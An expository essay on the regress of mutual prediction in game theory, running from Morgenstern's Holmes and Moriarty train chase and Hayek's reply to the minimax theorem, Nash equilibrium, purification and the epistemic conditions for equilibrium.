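# Infinite regress when agents predict each other: from Holmes and Moriarty to the computability of best responses

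## The Holmes and Moriarty game and the terms needed to analyse it

An infinite regress of mutual prediction arises when two agents, A and B, must each predict the other before choosing. A's choice depends on A's prediction of B, which depends on B's prediction of A, and so on, with no natural end. The problem belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It also belongs to the theory of computation, which studies what programs can and cannot work out.

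The standard example is a train chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. The economist Oskar Morgenstern used it in 1928 and again in 1935 to argue that only an arbitrary decision can end the regress of mutual predictions. He and the mathematician John von Neumann later included the chase in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding work of game theory, with a solution in which Holmes and Moriarty both choose at random. Game theorists still start from this example. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023), for instance, opens with Morgenstern's telling of it.

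### The chase

In Doyle's *The Final Problem*, Holmes flees London to escape Professor Moriarty, the head of a criminal organisation that Holmes is about to expose. At Victoria Station, he and Watson board the Continental express, which connects with a boat across the Channel. Moriarty reaches the platform as the train pulls out, too late to stop it. Holmes considers Moriarty his intellectual equal and expects him to do what Holmes would do as the pursuer, which is to hire a special train. The express stops at Canterbury and the boat always waits at least a quarter of an hour, so the special would catch them at the port. Holmes and Watson therefore get out at Canterbury and watch the special rush past. Holmes remarks that it would have been a masterstroke by Moriarty "had he deduced what I would deduce and acted accordingly."

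That remark is hard to reconcile with Holmes's reason for getting off at Canterbury. He predicted that Moriarty would follow by special train by assuming that Moriarty reasons as well as he does, but he escaped because Moriarty reasoned one step less. If Moriarty had really been his equal, he would have foreseen that Holmes would get off at Canterbury and stopped there too. But if Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on the train.

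### Capture or escape as a table

The economist Michael Carter's *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (1988) quotes the version of the story that von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed. Canterbury is the only stop before Dover. Each man must decide where to get out without knowing what the other has decided, and if they get out at the same station, Holmes can expect to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that players who cannot observe each other's choices must choose as if they were choosing simultaneously, even if one of them acts earlier, as when one man gets off his train before the other.

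A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs. A payoff is a number assigned to an outcome for each player, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. If only capture and escape matter, we can give capture a payoff of 1 for Moriarty and −1 for Holmes, and escape a payoff of −1 for Moriarty and 1 for Holmes. In the table, Holmes's payoff comes first in each pair.

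| | Moriarty stops at Canterbury | Moriarty goes on to Dover |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes gets out at Canterbury | capture (−1, 1) | escape (1, −1) |
| Holmes goes on to Dover | escape (1, −1) | capture (−1, 1) |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one man gains, the other loses. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in their game theory course, prefer the name "constant-sum", because the total must be the same in every cell but need not be zero. They also describe the simplest game of this kind, Matching Pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match, as Moriarty does, and the other wants them to differ. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also counted escaping from Dover as better for Holmes than only evading Moriarty at Canterbury. That changes the probabilities in their solution but not the following pattern.

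A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given choice of the others. Suppose that both men begin by planning on Dover, the bottom right cell, where Moriarty captures Holmes. Then let each in turn switch to his best response:

1. Against a Moriarty at Dover, Holmes does best at Canterbury, and escapes.
2. Against a Holmes at Canterbury, Moriarty does best at Canterbury, and captures him.
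3. Against a Moriarty at Canterbury, Holmes does best at Dover, and escapes.
4. Against a Holmes at Dover, Moriarty does best at Dover, and captures him.

The four steps cover all four cells and return to the start, so a fifth would repeat step 1, where Doyle ended his chase. Whichever man makes the last switch wins, but the table gives no reason for any switch to be the last. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because a cleverer player only repeats the cycle more times.

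The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses a river crossing to show how this differs from ordinary uncertainty. A traveller can take a safe bridge, a bridge under falling rocks with a 10% chance of death, or a bridge full of cobras with a 20% chance. The rocks and cobras do not respond to his reasoning, so he takes the safe bridge. But if a pursuer with a gun can wait for him at the far end of any bridge, she will expect him at the safe one. That gives him a reason to risk the rocks, which gives her a reason to wait at that bridge instead. She can work out any argument he has for choosing a particular bridge, so it also becomes an argument against that bridge.

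### Random choice, fixed points and equilibrium

So far each man has picked a definite station, which game theorists call a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with stated probabilities, such as tossing a coin to choose between Canterbury and Dover. When chance is involved, a player compares expected payoffs, which are averages of his possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

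Let Holmes go on to Dover with probability $p$ and Moriarty with probability $q$. They meet at Dover with probability $pq$ and at Canterbury with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, so the chance of capture is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. If Moriarty goes to Dover, he captures Holmes with probability $p$, and if he stops at Canterbury, he does so with probability $1-p$. His best response is therefore Dover when $p$ is above one half and Canterbury when it is below. When $p$ is exactly one half, both stations and any mixture of them are equally good. Holmes should choose the station Moriarty is less likely to choose, and he is indifferent only if $q$ is one half.

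The game can also be described in terms of forecasts. Suppose a function starts with a forecast of Holmes's station, lets Moriarty act on it, and returns Holmes's best response. This function maps "Dover" to "Canterbury" and "Canterbury" to "Dover", so whichever station is forecast, Holmes does best to go to the other. A fixed point is a value that a function maps to itself, as squaring maps 1 to 1, and this function has none among definite forecasts. The forecast "Dover with probability one half", however, gives Moriarty no reason to prefer either station. If he also chooses at even odds, Holmes has no reason to depart from the forecast. The forecast can then come true, but it need not, because Holmes would do equally well by choosing differently.

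A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Game Theory* writes the condition as

$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i$. Here $u_i$ is that player's expected payoff, $\sigma_i^*$ his equilibrium strategy and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ the equilibrium strategies of everyone else. An equilibrium is thus a fixed point of the operation that replaces every player's strategy with a best response to the rest. No cell of the table qualifies, because in every cell one of the men would rather have gone to the other station. Nor does any lopsided mixture. If $p$ were above one half, Moriarty would go to Dover for certain, and Holmes would then do best never to go there, which contradicts the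 supposition; a $p$ below one half fails in the same way. So Holmes must mix at even odds, and he is willing to do that only if Moriarty does too. Both men tossing a fair coin is the single equilibrium of the capture-or-escape game, and Moriarty catches Holmes half the time.

The entry also explains in words that in equilibrium, every player's action is the best one for him given his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. If an outcome is not an equilibrium, then some player chose poorly or held a mistaken belief. In Doyle's ending, Moriarty chose well given his belief that Holmes would go to Dover, but that belief was mistaken.

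### Common knowledge

The players can use the table only if both know it, and the regress requires more. Holmes must know that Moriarty knows the train stops at Canterbury, Moriarty must know that Holmes knows this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes mutual knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, from common knowledge, where everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and at every further level without end. In game theory, complete information means that the description of the game is common knowledge among its players (*Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, 2012).

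Common knowledge is an infinite chain in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, yet a single announcement can create it. If each student in a class privately knows that the instructor will be late, the class has mutual knowledge. When one student says it aloud, every level of the chain becomes true at once. Holmes's problem therefore cannot come from the length of the chain alone.

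An example from the economist Thomas Schelling, which the encyclopedia also discusses, helps to identify the source of the problem. A husband and wife lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects them to go, and so on without end. But if he expects her on the second floor, his best response is to go there, and her best response to that is to go there too. Each step of the reasoning confirms the one before it, while in the chase each step overturns it. The Holmes and Moriarty game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, whereas a couple in a store with four floors have four, and their difficulty is to settle on the same one.

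### Programs and what they can compute

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step on some input. It halts on that input if it stops after finitely many steps and leaves an answer; otherwise it runs for ever. A total program halts on every input, and a problem is computable if some total program gives the right answer in every case. Finding Holmes's best response to a known station is computable, because a program can read Moriarty's station and print the other one. But suppose Holmes's program finds Moriarty's station by running Moriarty's program, which in turn finds Holmes's station by running Holmes's program. Each run starts another, so neither program halts. A problem can also have a right answer in every case without being computable. Every program either halts on a given input or does not, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine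 which for all programs and all inputs.

### Three questions about the regress

It is easy to treat the regress as one problem with one solution. At least three questions are in play:

- Does a consistent set of predictions exist, one that stays correct when everybody acts on it?
- Could a player compute it?
- Do real players reason towards it?

The literature often fails to separate whether an equilibrium exists, how players would find it, and what people actually do. Encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* calls it the central dogma of the field that rational players will always play a Nash equilibrium. That claim goes from an equilibrium existing to people playing it, without explaining how they would find it. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* lists the forms in which theorists have since studied Morgenstern's problem, from infinite hierarchies of belief, which no one could write out in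 full, to models of players who think one or two steps ahead.

In 1928, the year Morgenstern first used the chase, von Neumann published his minimax theorem, which proved that every two-player zero-sum game has optimal strategies if the players may randomise. The proof was an achievement separate from the idea of randomising. Carter reports that in 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proposed crediting Émile Borel with starting game theory, based on notes from the 1920s. Von Neumann objected that Borel had been unable to prove the theorem. The theorem establishes that optimal strategies exist, but not that players will find or use them.

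We can study whether a player could compute a consistent prediction by proving what programs can and cannot do, and by constructing programs that make such predictions. In the capture-or-escape game, a few lines of algebra are enough to find a consistent prediction. The problem becomes difficult when Holmes has no table to work from and must respond to whatever an arbitrary program will do. Even if no program can do this against every opponent, one might still do it against most of the opponents anyone meets.

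Experiments and field data are needed to establish what real players do. Everyday life shows that people do not usually reason in circles forever, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its example of a fugitive choosing between bridges, but it doesn't show where they stop or why. One family of models, level-k reasoning, assumes that a level-0 player follows some simple rule and that a level-k player best responds to a level-(k−1) player. If a level-0 Holmes rides to Dover, the end of the line, a level-1 Moriarty goes there too and a level-2 Holmes gets off at Canterbury, as in Doyle's story.

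*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) separates two assumptions within equilibrium, best response and mutual consistency. Mutual consistency requires players' beliefs about each other to match what they actually do. Level-k models drop this requirement but keep best response. Quantal response models relax best response by letting players make errors, but still assume that their beliefs correctly allow for everyone's errors. An experimenter who finds people away from equilibrium therefore still has to work out which assumption failed. Observing equilibrium frequencies does not establish that people are playing the equilibrium either. If half of a crowd of Moriartys were at level 1 and half at level 3, half would go to Dover and half would stop at Canterbury, as the equilibrium requires, even though none of them chose at random.

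## Morgenstern's argument that perfect foresight defeats itself

Morgenstern came to the Holmes and Moriarty problem through business forecasting. At Harvard in the 1920s, he studied the "ABC curves", with which the Harvard Economic Service tried to predict business conditions from regular patterns in past data. As Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers*, he used his time there to write *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), which appeared in Austria in 1928. Morgenstern objected that an economy is too complex for anyone to find such patterns in it. He also argued that even in a simple economy, people who believe a forecast react to it and thereby make it false, which he illustrated with Moriarty's pursuit of Holmes.

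In the lines of Morgenstern's story that Leonard (2010) translates in *Wrestling with Complexity*, Holmes and Moriarty each keep correcting for the other's last correction until "there would have come no action", or else the less intelligent man gives himself up at Victoria Station because flight has become pointless. Neither ending takes place at Canterbury or Dover. Surrender makes sense only if both men know which of them is the weaker reasoner, so in Morgenstern's story two equal reasoners would be unable to act.

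He used the passage again in his 1935 article "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium", this time against economists' theory of equilibrium, a state in which everyone's plans fit together. His 1928 argument is about a forecaster whose public reacts to him, whereas in the 1935 article everyone in the economy is a forecaster. Some economists held that equilibrium requires perfect foresight, which Morgenstern took to mean correct knowledge of the whole future, including what everyone else will do.

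The economist David Glasner quotes the main passages of Morgenstern's article in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017). Morgenstern's first objection is that perfect foresight is unrealistic, because a theory that assumes it has no ordinary people in it, only "exactly equal demi-gods". Economists could reply that physicists also learn a good deal from frictionless planes. Morgenstern expected them to retreat to some limited kind of foresight instead, and demanded that they state the limits precisely. He thought the limits would have to be so narrow that the theory would lose the full rationality it was supposed to have. His second objection is that perfect foresight contradicts itself. The comparison with frictionless planes doesn't answer this objection, because we can imagine such a plane, but nothing could fit a contradictory description.

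### The steps of the argument

The argument for the contradiction has five steps:

1. A person with perfect foresight knows the individual acts of everyone whose conduct matters to him.
2. Those acts depend on what the others foresee, and they foresee his acts. His forecast must therefore contain their forecasts of him, which contain his forecasts of them, and so on.
3. No further piece of knowledge ends this chain. It ends "only through an arbitrary act", which Morgenstern also calls a resolution: someone simply decides.
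4. People with perfect foresight would foresee the resolution as well and respond to it, so the chain starts again.
5. Unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are therefore irreconcilable.

Suppose Holmes decides, for no particular reason, to ride on to Dover. If Moriarty foresees this, he goes to Dover too. If Holmes foresees that, he has a good reason to get out at Canterbury instead. The arbitrary decision ends the chain of predictions only if the other man fails to foresee it.

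For this game, we can reach the same conclusion without an infinite chain. If Moriarty foresees Holmes's station, his best response is to get out there too, while Holmes's best response to foreseeing Moriarty's station is to get out at a different one. No pair of choices does both, so the two men cannot both have perfect foresight and both act on it.

Two people who predict each other can sometimes both have perfect foresight without contradiction. Schelling's couple in the department store could, because both want to end up on the same floor.

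Whether others would foresee the arbitrary act depends on whether foresight includes chance outcomes. Suppose Holmes resolves to toss a coin. Moriarty might foresee the toss and know the odds without knowing how the coin will land. Morgenstern's strict definition requires more, because unlimited foresight covers the coin as well. If each man knew how the other's coin would land, he would respond to the result, and the two incompatible conditions would return. In von Neumann's solution, both men choose at random, and each knows the other's probabilities but not which station he will choose. The solution thus keeps equilibrium by giving up unlimited foresight. Morgenstern's conclusion holds for foresight in his sense, but it doesn't rule out an equilibrium between players who know a little less.

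### Short chains, outside observers and layers of knowledge

Morgenstern qualified the argument in the same article by granting that the chains of reaction we can observe break off early. His objection to perfect foresight still holds, because a man who stops after two steps has not foreseen the later ones. The early stop also does not show that an arbitrary act ended the chain. He may have run out of time, believed that his rival would think no further, or seen that more thought would not change his choice, and an observer who knows only that he stopped can't tell which of these happened.

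Morgenstern also distinguished people inside the economy from an observer outside it. Suppose an observer knows in advance that Holmes will get out at Canterbury and Moriarty will go on to Dover. Neither man responds to the observer's knowledge, so it creates no contradiction. This holds only while the observer stays silent, because Holmes and Moriarty could respond to an announced forecast. One of the two men could also have perfect foresight if the other lacked it. Moriarty would always catch Holmes if he alone could foresee the other's station, and Holmes would always escape if he alone could. The contradiction arises only when both people foresee each other's choices and respond to them, so Morgenstern's argument depends on his demi-gods being equal.

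His remaining suggestion was to arrange knowledge in layers, as in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's theory of types. Russell devised the theory to deal with paradoxes such as the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. He assigned every object a level, or type, and allowed a set to contain only objects from the level below. No set can then contain itself, and the paradoxical set can't be defined.

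Morgenstern illustrated how the idea applies to knowledge but did not develop it. In the chase, the bottom layer might hold facts about trains and stations. The next would hold Holmes's knowledge of what Moriarty knows about the trains, and the one above would hold Moriarty's knowledge of that knowledge. Each item concerns only lower layers, so no forecast has to contain itself.

The layers remove the circle, but they also prevent Holmes and Moriarty from each foreseeing all of the other's reasoning. To do so, each would have to stand at least one layer above the other. If Moriarty's reasoning reaches the third layer and Holmes's the fourth, Holmes can foresee Moriarty, but Moriarty cannot fully foresee Holmes. There is also no top layer from which anyone could survey all the others, so "unlimited" foresight no longer has a clear meaning. Layering gives us a consistent way to describe people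 who foresee each other incompletely, but not the demi-gods, and to that extent it supports Morgenstern's conclusion.

### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek changed the terms of this dispute in an address to the London Economic Club in November 1936. In *Economics and knowledge*, Hayek (1937) calls the relation between equilibrium and foresight "somewhat hotly debated" and cites Morgenstern's article in a note. He argues that correct foresight is "the defining characteristic of a state of equilibrium", rather than something people must have before they can reach one. In his view, a society is in equilibrium when each person's plan expects exactly the actions that the others intend to take, and all the plans assume the same external facts.

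Hayek illustrates this with house-building. Brickmakers, plumbers and other suppliers each produce materials for a certain number of houses, while future buyers save money to pay for houses. If they are all preparing for the same number, they are in equilibrium, and everyone may be able to carry out his plan. An accident, bad weather or an invention can still upset this equilibrium from outside. But if the brickmakers are preparing for more houses than the buyers are saving for, the plans were incompatible from the start, and somebody will have to change his plan even without an outside disturbance.

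These people need correct expectations only about the points that matter to their decisions, not about the whole future, and the equilibrium lasts only as long as those expectations stay correct. Hayek later narrows the requirement to what a person is bound to find out while carrying out his plan. He may be ignorant of facts that would have changed the plan if he had come across them. Some equilibria therefore exist only because certain people have no chance to learn such facts.

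Hayek thus rejects the starting point of Morgenstern's argument, that equilibrium requires unlimited foresight and that this foresight must exist before equilibrium can. He accepts that people's acts depend on their forecasts of each other, and remarks that the usual treatment of equilibrium involves some circular reasoning because one person's decisions are another person's data. He could accept everything Morgenstern proved about agents with unlimited foresight and keep his own concept of equilibrium, because that concept doesn't assume such agents.

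The chase looks less like a paradox under Hayek's definition. If each man picks the best station given his forecast, the loser must have forecast wrongly, so their plans are never compatible. Glasner concludes that correct foresight is impossible here because the game has no equilibrium, not the other way round.

Glasner limits this conclusion to a single chase in which neither man can use a mixed strategy, and he associates the mixed equilibrium with repeated encounters. But the mixed equilibrium doesn't require repetition. Holmes can toss a coin at Victoria, which hides his destination as well on one journey as on many. Glasner's single chase has no equilibrium because it rules out random choice.

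Glasner also argues that Morgenstern mistook a statement about what would be true in equilibrium for one about what brings equilibrium about. That seems a little harsh, since Morgenstern was attacking what he believed other economists meant by perfect foresight, and he ended the passage by asking whether equilibrium theory had any proven connection with assumptions about foresight. Hayek connected the two by defining equilibrium in terms of correct expectations. Glasner, following the historian Carlo Zappia, thinks Hayek was probably replying to Morgenstern. He also remembers Hayek telling him, many years later, that Hayek's own 1928 paper had already described equilibrium in this way.

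Defining equilibrium doesn't show that anyone ever reaches it. In a comment on Glasner's essay, Mark Buchanan objected that a concept that only describes what would have to be true in equilibrium has almost no bearing on real economies. Glasner answered that plane geometry can be useful on a round earth, depending on the problem. Hayek had raised the difficulty himself. He complained that economists' usual assumption of a perfect market, in which everyone automatically knows whatever matters to him, brought back a "quasi-omniscient individual", who closely resembles Morgenstern's demi-god. He wrote that people who know everything are in equilibrium only because economists define equilibrium that way. The claim that real economies tend towards equilibrium is empirical, and to support it economists would have to explain how people acquire the knowledge they need.

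Here Hayek runs into a similar regress. Even if tastes and technology stay fixed, each person's circumstances include what other people do, and those people change their decisions as they gain experience. He sees no reason why these changes should ever end. Morgenstern's two men reason in circles before either has bought a ticket, while Hayek's traders may keep changing their decisions for years, making real purchases and taking real losses along the way.

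### How far the example generalises

Although hypothetical, the chase is a counterexample that refutes the claim that any group of rational people could have perfect foresight of one another and act on it. But a single case cannot establish Morgenstern's own general claim that perfect foresight and economic equilibrium are "irreconcilable."

Even in the chase, the forecast that each man will go to Dover with probability one half is consistent, as the algebra in the previous section showed. A player who reasons one best response at a time won't find this forecast unless he happens to start there, so the failure of his search doesn't prove that no consistent prediction exists. Morgenstern did establish that this way of reasoning never settles on a definite choice of station.

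Morgenstern extended the argument to markets in a single sentence, asserting that the paradox gets much worse when more than two people are involved, as in exchange. He gave no reason beyond the endless chain, and having more people can also make the problem easier. A farmer among thousands needs a fair idea of the price of wheat, which no other single farmer's plans affect much. Hayek wonders in a note whether every individual has to be right, or whether it is enough for their mistakes to cancel out and leave the total quantities the same. He thinks equilibrium in the strict sense requires everyone to be right, but that a looser concept might sometimes be useful.

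In some markets the chain does not go round in a circle at all. Hayek mentions duopoly, a market with two sellers, as one of the puzzles that led economists to study foresight. Suppose that two sellers bring quantities $a$ and $b$ of some good to market, that production costs nothing, and that the price is $12 - a - b$. The first seller earns $a(12 - a - b)$, which is greatest when

$$a = \frac{12 - b}{2},$$

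and the same rule with the letters exchanged holds for the second. If the first seller expects his rival to bring nothing, he brings 6. The rival's best response to 6 is 3, the best response to 3 is 4.5, and the next is 3.75. Each step halves the distance to 4, so the chain closes in on 4 without ever reaching it, and it does so from any other starting point as well. Neither seller has to follow it, because he can set $a$ equal to $b$ in the formula and get 4 at once. If each expects the other to bring 4, each does best to bring 4, and both forecasts are correct. This chain of mutual prediction is as endless as the one between Holmes and Moriarty, yet the sellers can settle it by an act of knowledge.

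## Equilibrium as an answer: mixed strategies and infinite hierarchies of belief

The two sellers can stop reasoning because the quantity 4 is a best response to itself. Holmes and Moriarty can stop for a similar reason in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 solution, which gives each man a probability that he has no reason to change even when he knows the other's.

### The 1944 solution

In their version, Moriarty gets 100 points for catching Holmes at either station. He gets 0 if he goes on to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury, since Holmes is still in England. He gets −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover to the Continent. Holmes's payoffs are the negatives of Moriarty's.

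| Moriarty's payoff | Holmes gets out at Canterbury | Holmes goes on to Dover |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | 100 | −50 |
| Moriarty goes on to Dover | 0 | 100 |

Let Holmes again go to Dover with probability $p$ and Moriarty with probability $q$. Moriarty expects $100p$ at Dover and $100(1-p) - 50p = 100 - 150p$ at Canterbury. Holmes wants the larger of these two numbers to be as small as possible. One rises with $p$ and the other falls, so he should make them equal:

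$$100p = 100 - 150p, \qquad p = 0.4.$$

Moriarty then expects 40 at either station. He can set his own probability $q$ in the same way. He expects $150q - 50$ if Holmes goes to Dover and $100 - 100q$ if Holmes gets out at Canterbury. These are equal at $q = 0.6$, where both are 40, which is the value of the game.

With these probabilities, the two men meet at Dover 24 per cent of the time and at Canterbury another 24 per cent, so Moriarty has a 48 per cent chance of catching Holmes. Holmes has a 16 per cent chance of escaping through Dover and a 36 per cent chance of evading Moriarty at Canterbury. Carter gives the same probabilities and percentages.

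Dover is the better escape, yet Holmes goes there less often than to Canterbury. To see why, write $-d$ in place of −50. The same algebra gives

$$p = \frac{100}{200 + d}, \qquad q = \frac{100 + d}{200 + d}.$$

When $d$ is 0, both probabilities are one half, as in the capture-or-escape game. As $d$ grows, Moriarty goes to Dover more often, so Holmes goes there less often. The 48 per cent therefore depends on setting $d = 50$, a value that Doyle's story doesn't determine. With $d = 100$, the figure would be about 44 per cent.

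Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* recommends the solution over a pair of fair coins because it lowers Holmes's risk of death from 50 to 48 per cent. That reason isn't quite right, because by the article's own figures Holmes expects to lose 37.5 points with two fair coins and 40 in the solution. The problem with fair coins is that Moriarty would have no reason to toss his. If Holmes chose at even odds, Moriarty would go to Dover every time and expect to gain 50.

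Von Neumann and Morgenstern add in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria. Carter finds this extraordinary, because Holmes will end up either alive or dead and the 48 per cent is only a chance calculated beforehand. That criticism seems harsh for what may be a joke. His objection to their complaint that Doyle misleads readers by letting Holmes win outright is stronger. Holmes at Canterbury and Moriarty at Dover is the most likely of the four outcomes, and a story has to end in one of them. The footnote also refers to Morgenstern's 1928 suggestion that the loser might as well give up before the journey. On the 1944 payoffs, Holmes would lose 100 points by surrendering and an average of 40 by travelling, so he should take the train.

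We can write Moriarty's expected payoff for any pair of probabilities as

$$M(p, q) = 40 + 250\,(p - 0.4)(q - 0.6).$$

If Holmes chooses 0.4, the product is zero and Moriarty expects 40 whatever he does. If Moriarty chooses 0.6, Holmes likewise expects to lose 40 whatever he does. When Moriarty predicts that Holmes will go to Dover with probability 0.4, he has no reason to change from 0.6. Holmes predicts this and has no reason to change from 0.4. Moriarty predicts that Holmes has predicted it, and he still has no reason to change. The chain of predictions is as long as before, but every step repeats the same two numbers, so neither man gains by thinking one step further.

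### The existence theorems

The minimax theorem applies to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. As Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states it, the highest expected gain that one player can guarantee himself equals the lowest expected loss that the other can guarantee not to exceed. In the chase, this means

$$\max_q \min_p M(p,q) = \min_p \max_q M(p,q) = 40.$$

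If both men must pick a definite station, their guarantees differ. Moriarty can guarantee himself only 0, by going to Dover. Holmes cannot guarantee to lose less than 100, because Moriarty may be waiting at either station. Which of these two amounts Moriarty can secure depends on who predicts whom. Once both can randomise, their guarantees meet at 40, and neither gains by correctly predicting the other's probabilities.

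A player can also find his part of the solution without predicting his opponent. Holmes only has to work out the worst result of each $p$ and choose the $p$ whose worst result is least bad. He needs to know his own payoffs and Moriarty's options, but not how Moriarty thinks.

This shortcut works because one man's loss is the other's gain. For games in general, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that if there are finitely many players with finitely many strategies each, at least one equilibrium exists in mixed strategies. His proof has four steps:

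1. Take any set of mixed strategies $\sigma$, one for each player. For each player $i$ and each of his pure strategies $a$, calculate how much he would gain by switching to it, counting losses as zero: $g_{ia} = \max\big(0,\; u_i(a, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\big)$.
2. Raise the probability of each pure strategy by its gain, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. If $c_{ia}$ is the old probability, the new one is
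$$c'_{ia} = \frac{c_{ia} + g_{ia}}{1 + \sum_b g_{ib}}.$$
3. This map is continuous, which means that small changes in the old probabilities make only small changes in the new ones. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies to continuous maps from a solid region of this shape into itself, and it guarantees a point that the map leaves where it is.
4. At such a point, each player uses at least one pure strategy that does no better than his average, so its gain is zero. The map can leave its probability unchanged only if the denominator is 1, and then all his gains are zero. No player can gain by switching, so the point is an equilibrium.

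The function that swapped the forecasts "Dover" and "Canterbury" had no fixed point because there was nothing between those two values. Allowing forecasts to be probabilities fills the gap. In one dimension, Brouwer's theorem is just the fact that a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal.

Nash's first proof, in a 1950 note, worked directly with best responses. *Equilibrium points in n-person games by John Nash* (Aldrich, 2018) reproduces the note. As $q$ rises past 0.6, Holmes's best response jumps from always going to Dover to never going there. At exactly 0.6, every probability of going to Dover is a best response, and these probabilities fill the gap. Nash used a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani that covers such cases.

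### Why would anyone randomise?

The formula for $M$ also shows the weakness of the solution. Against a Moriarty who goes to Dover with probability 0.6, Holmes loses 40 on average whether he rides to Dover, gets out at Canterbury or chooses between them at random with any probabilities. The economists Roger Koppl and J. Barkley Rosser, whose proof about computability comes up in the next section, object that nothing compels a player to randomise against an opponent who randomises correctly. Holmes might as well ride to Dover, but if Moriarty expects that, the regress starts again.

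Every equilibrium in which someone mixes has the same weakness, because that player gains nothing by mixing in the equilibrium proportions. Nash showed that an equilibrium strategy uses only pure strategies that are optimal against the others' strategies, so a player who mixes two of them must find them equally good. In *Rationality and Best Response*, Frahm (2015) cites the economist Ariel Rubinstein's complaint that randomising devices give a nonsensical picture of real conflicts, and quotes the philosopher Mathias Risse's verdict that the usual arguments for Nash equilibrium "either fail entirely or have a very limited scope." Whether people mix in the right proportions anyway has to be tested with laboratory and sports data.

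One reply is that mixing protects Holmes. If he goes to Dover with probability 0.4, he loses 40 on average against any Moriarty, even one who can read his mind up to the moment of the draw. If he rides to Dover for certain, he risks losing 100. This is a good reason to mix if Holmes doesn't know what he is up against, but not if he is sure that Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6. If he expects Moriarty to favour Dover even more, he should get out at Canterbury. Mixing also guarantees Holmes only an average payoff, not a 52 per cent chance of survival. Against a Moriarty who always stops at Canterbury, the same mixture gets Holmes killed 60 per cent of the time, and his average loss stays at 40 because escaping through Dover is worth more to him than escaping at Canterbury.

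Outside zero-sum games, the reply can fail altogether, as one of Nash's examples shows. The first player chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and the first player's payoff is listed first.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| b | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

In the mixed equilibrium, the first player chooses a with probability 1/4, the second chooses α with probability 3/8, and each has an expected payoff of −0.25. But if the second player chooses α, the first player's mixture earns him −2.75 on average. By choosing a with probability 3/4 instead, he could guarantee himself the same expected payoff as in equilibrium, whatever the second player did.

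The game theorist John Harsanyi gave a different reply in 1973, which theorists call purification. He added small private whims to the payoffs. Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty each slightly prefer one station for reasons of their own. The preference can be anything up to 5 points in either direction, with every value equally likely, and each man knows only his own. In the equilibrium of this game, Holmes goes to Dover if he prefers it by more than about 0.96 points, and Moriarty goes there unless he prefers Canterbury by more than about 1.04. Neither tosses a coin, and each strictly prefers the station he picks unless his whim falls exactly on the borderline. Moriarty therefore expects Holmes to go to Dover with a probability of 40.4 per cent, and Holmes expects Moriarty to go there with a probability of 60.4 per cent. As the whims shrink, these figures approach 40 and 60. Harsanyi proved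 that the mixed equilibria of almost all finite games arise in this way.

Purification gives each man a reason for his choice, but it requires each to have whims that his opponent cannot see but whose range the opponent knows. The two borderlines must also be best responses to each other, so the argument assumes that people are in equilibrium and explains how they can then be unpredictable without meaning to be.

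### Mixtures as beliefs

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) also do without whims. In their account, Holmes picks a definite station, and "40 per cent Dover" is the probability Moriarty gives to Holmes picking Dover. They call this kind of belief a conjecture. The two men's conjectures form the equilibrium, so the theory doesn't have to explain why either man would toss a coin.

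They then ask what the players must know for their conjectures to form an equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. Here, knowing something means giving it probability 1, and a rational player maximises his expected payoff given his beliefs.

In the chase, their proof gives specific probabilities. Suppose Holmes thinks that Moriarty may go to either station. Since Holmes knows that Moriarty is rational, both stations must be best responses to Moriarty's conjecture about Holmes, which requires that conjecture to give Dover a probability of 0.4. The same argument with the names swapped shows that Holmes's conjecture about Moriarty gives Dover a probability of 0.6. If either man were certain of the other's station, reasoning from what they know about each other would go through all four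 cells of the table and end in a contradiction.

This requires only one level of knowledge. Holmes has to know Moriarty's conjecture, but Moriarty need not know that Holmes knows it. Many theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had written as if equilibrium required common knowledge. Each player seems to play his part because the other does, and the other because the first does, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger grant that this regress sounds related to common knowledge, but call the connection "murky".

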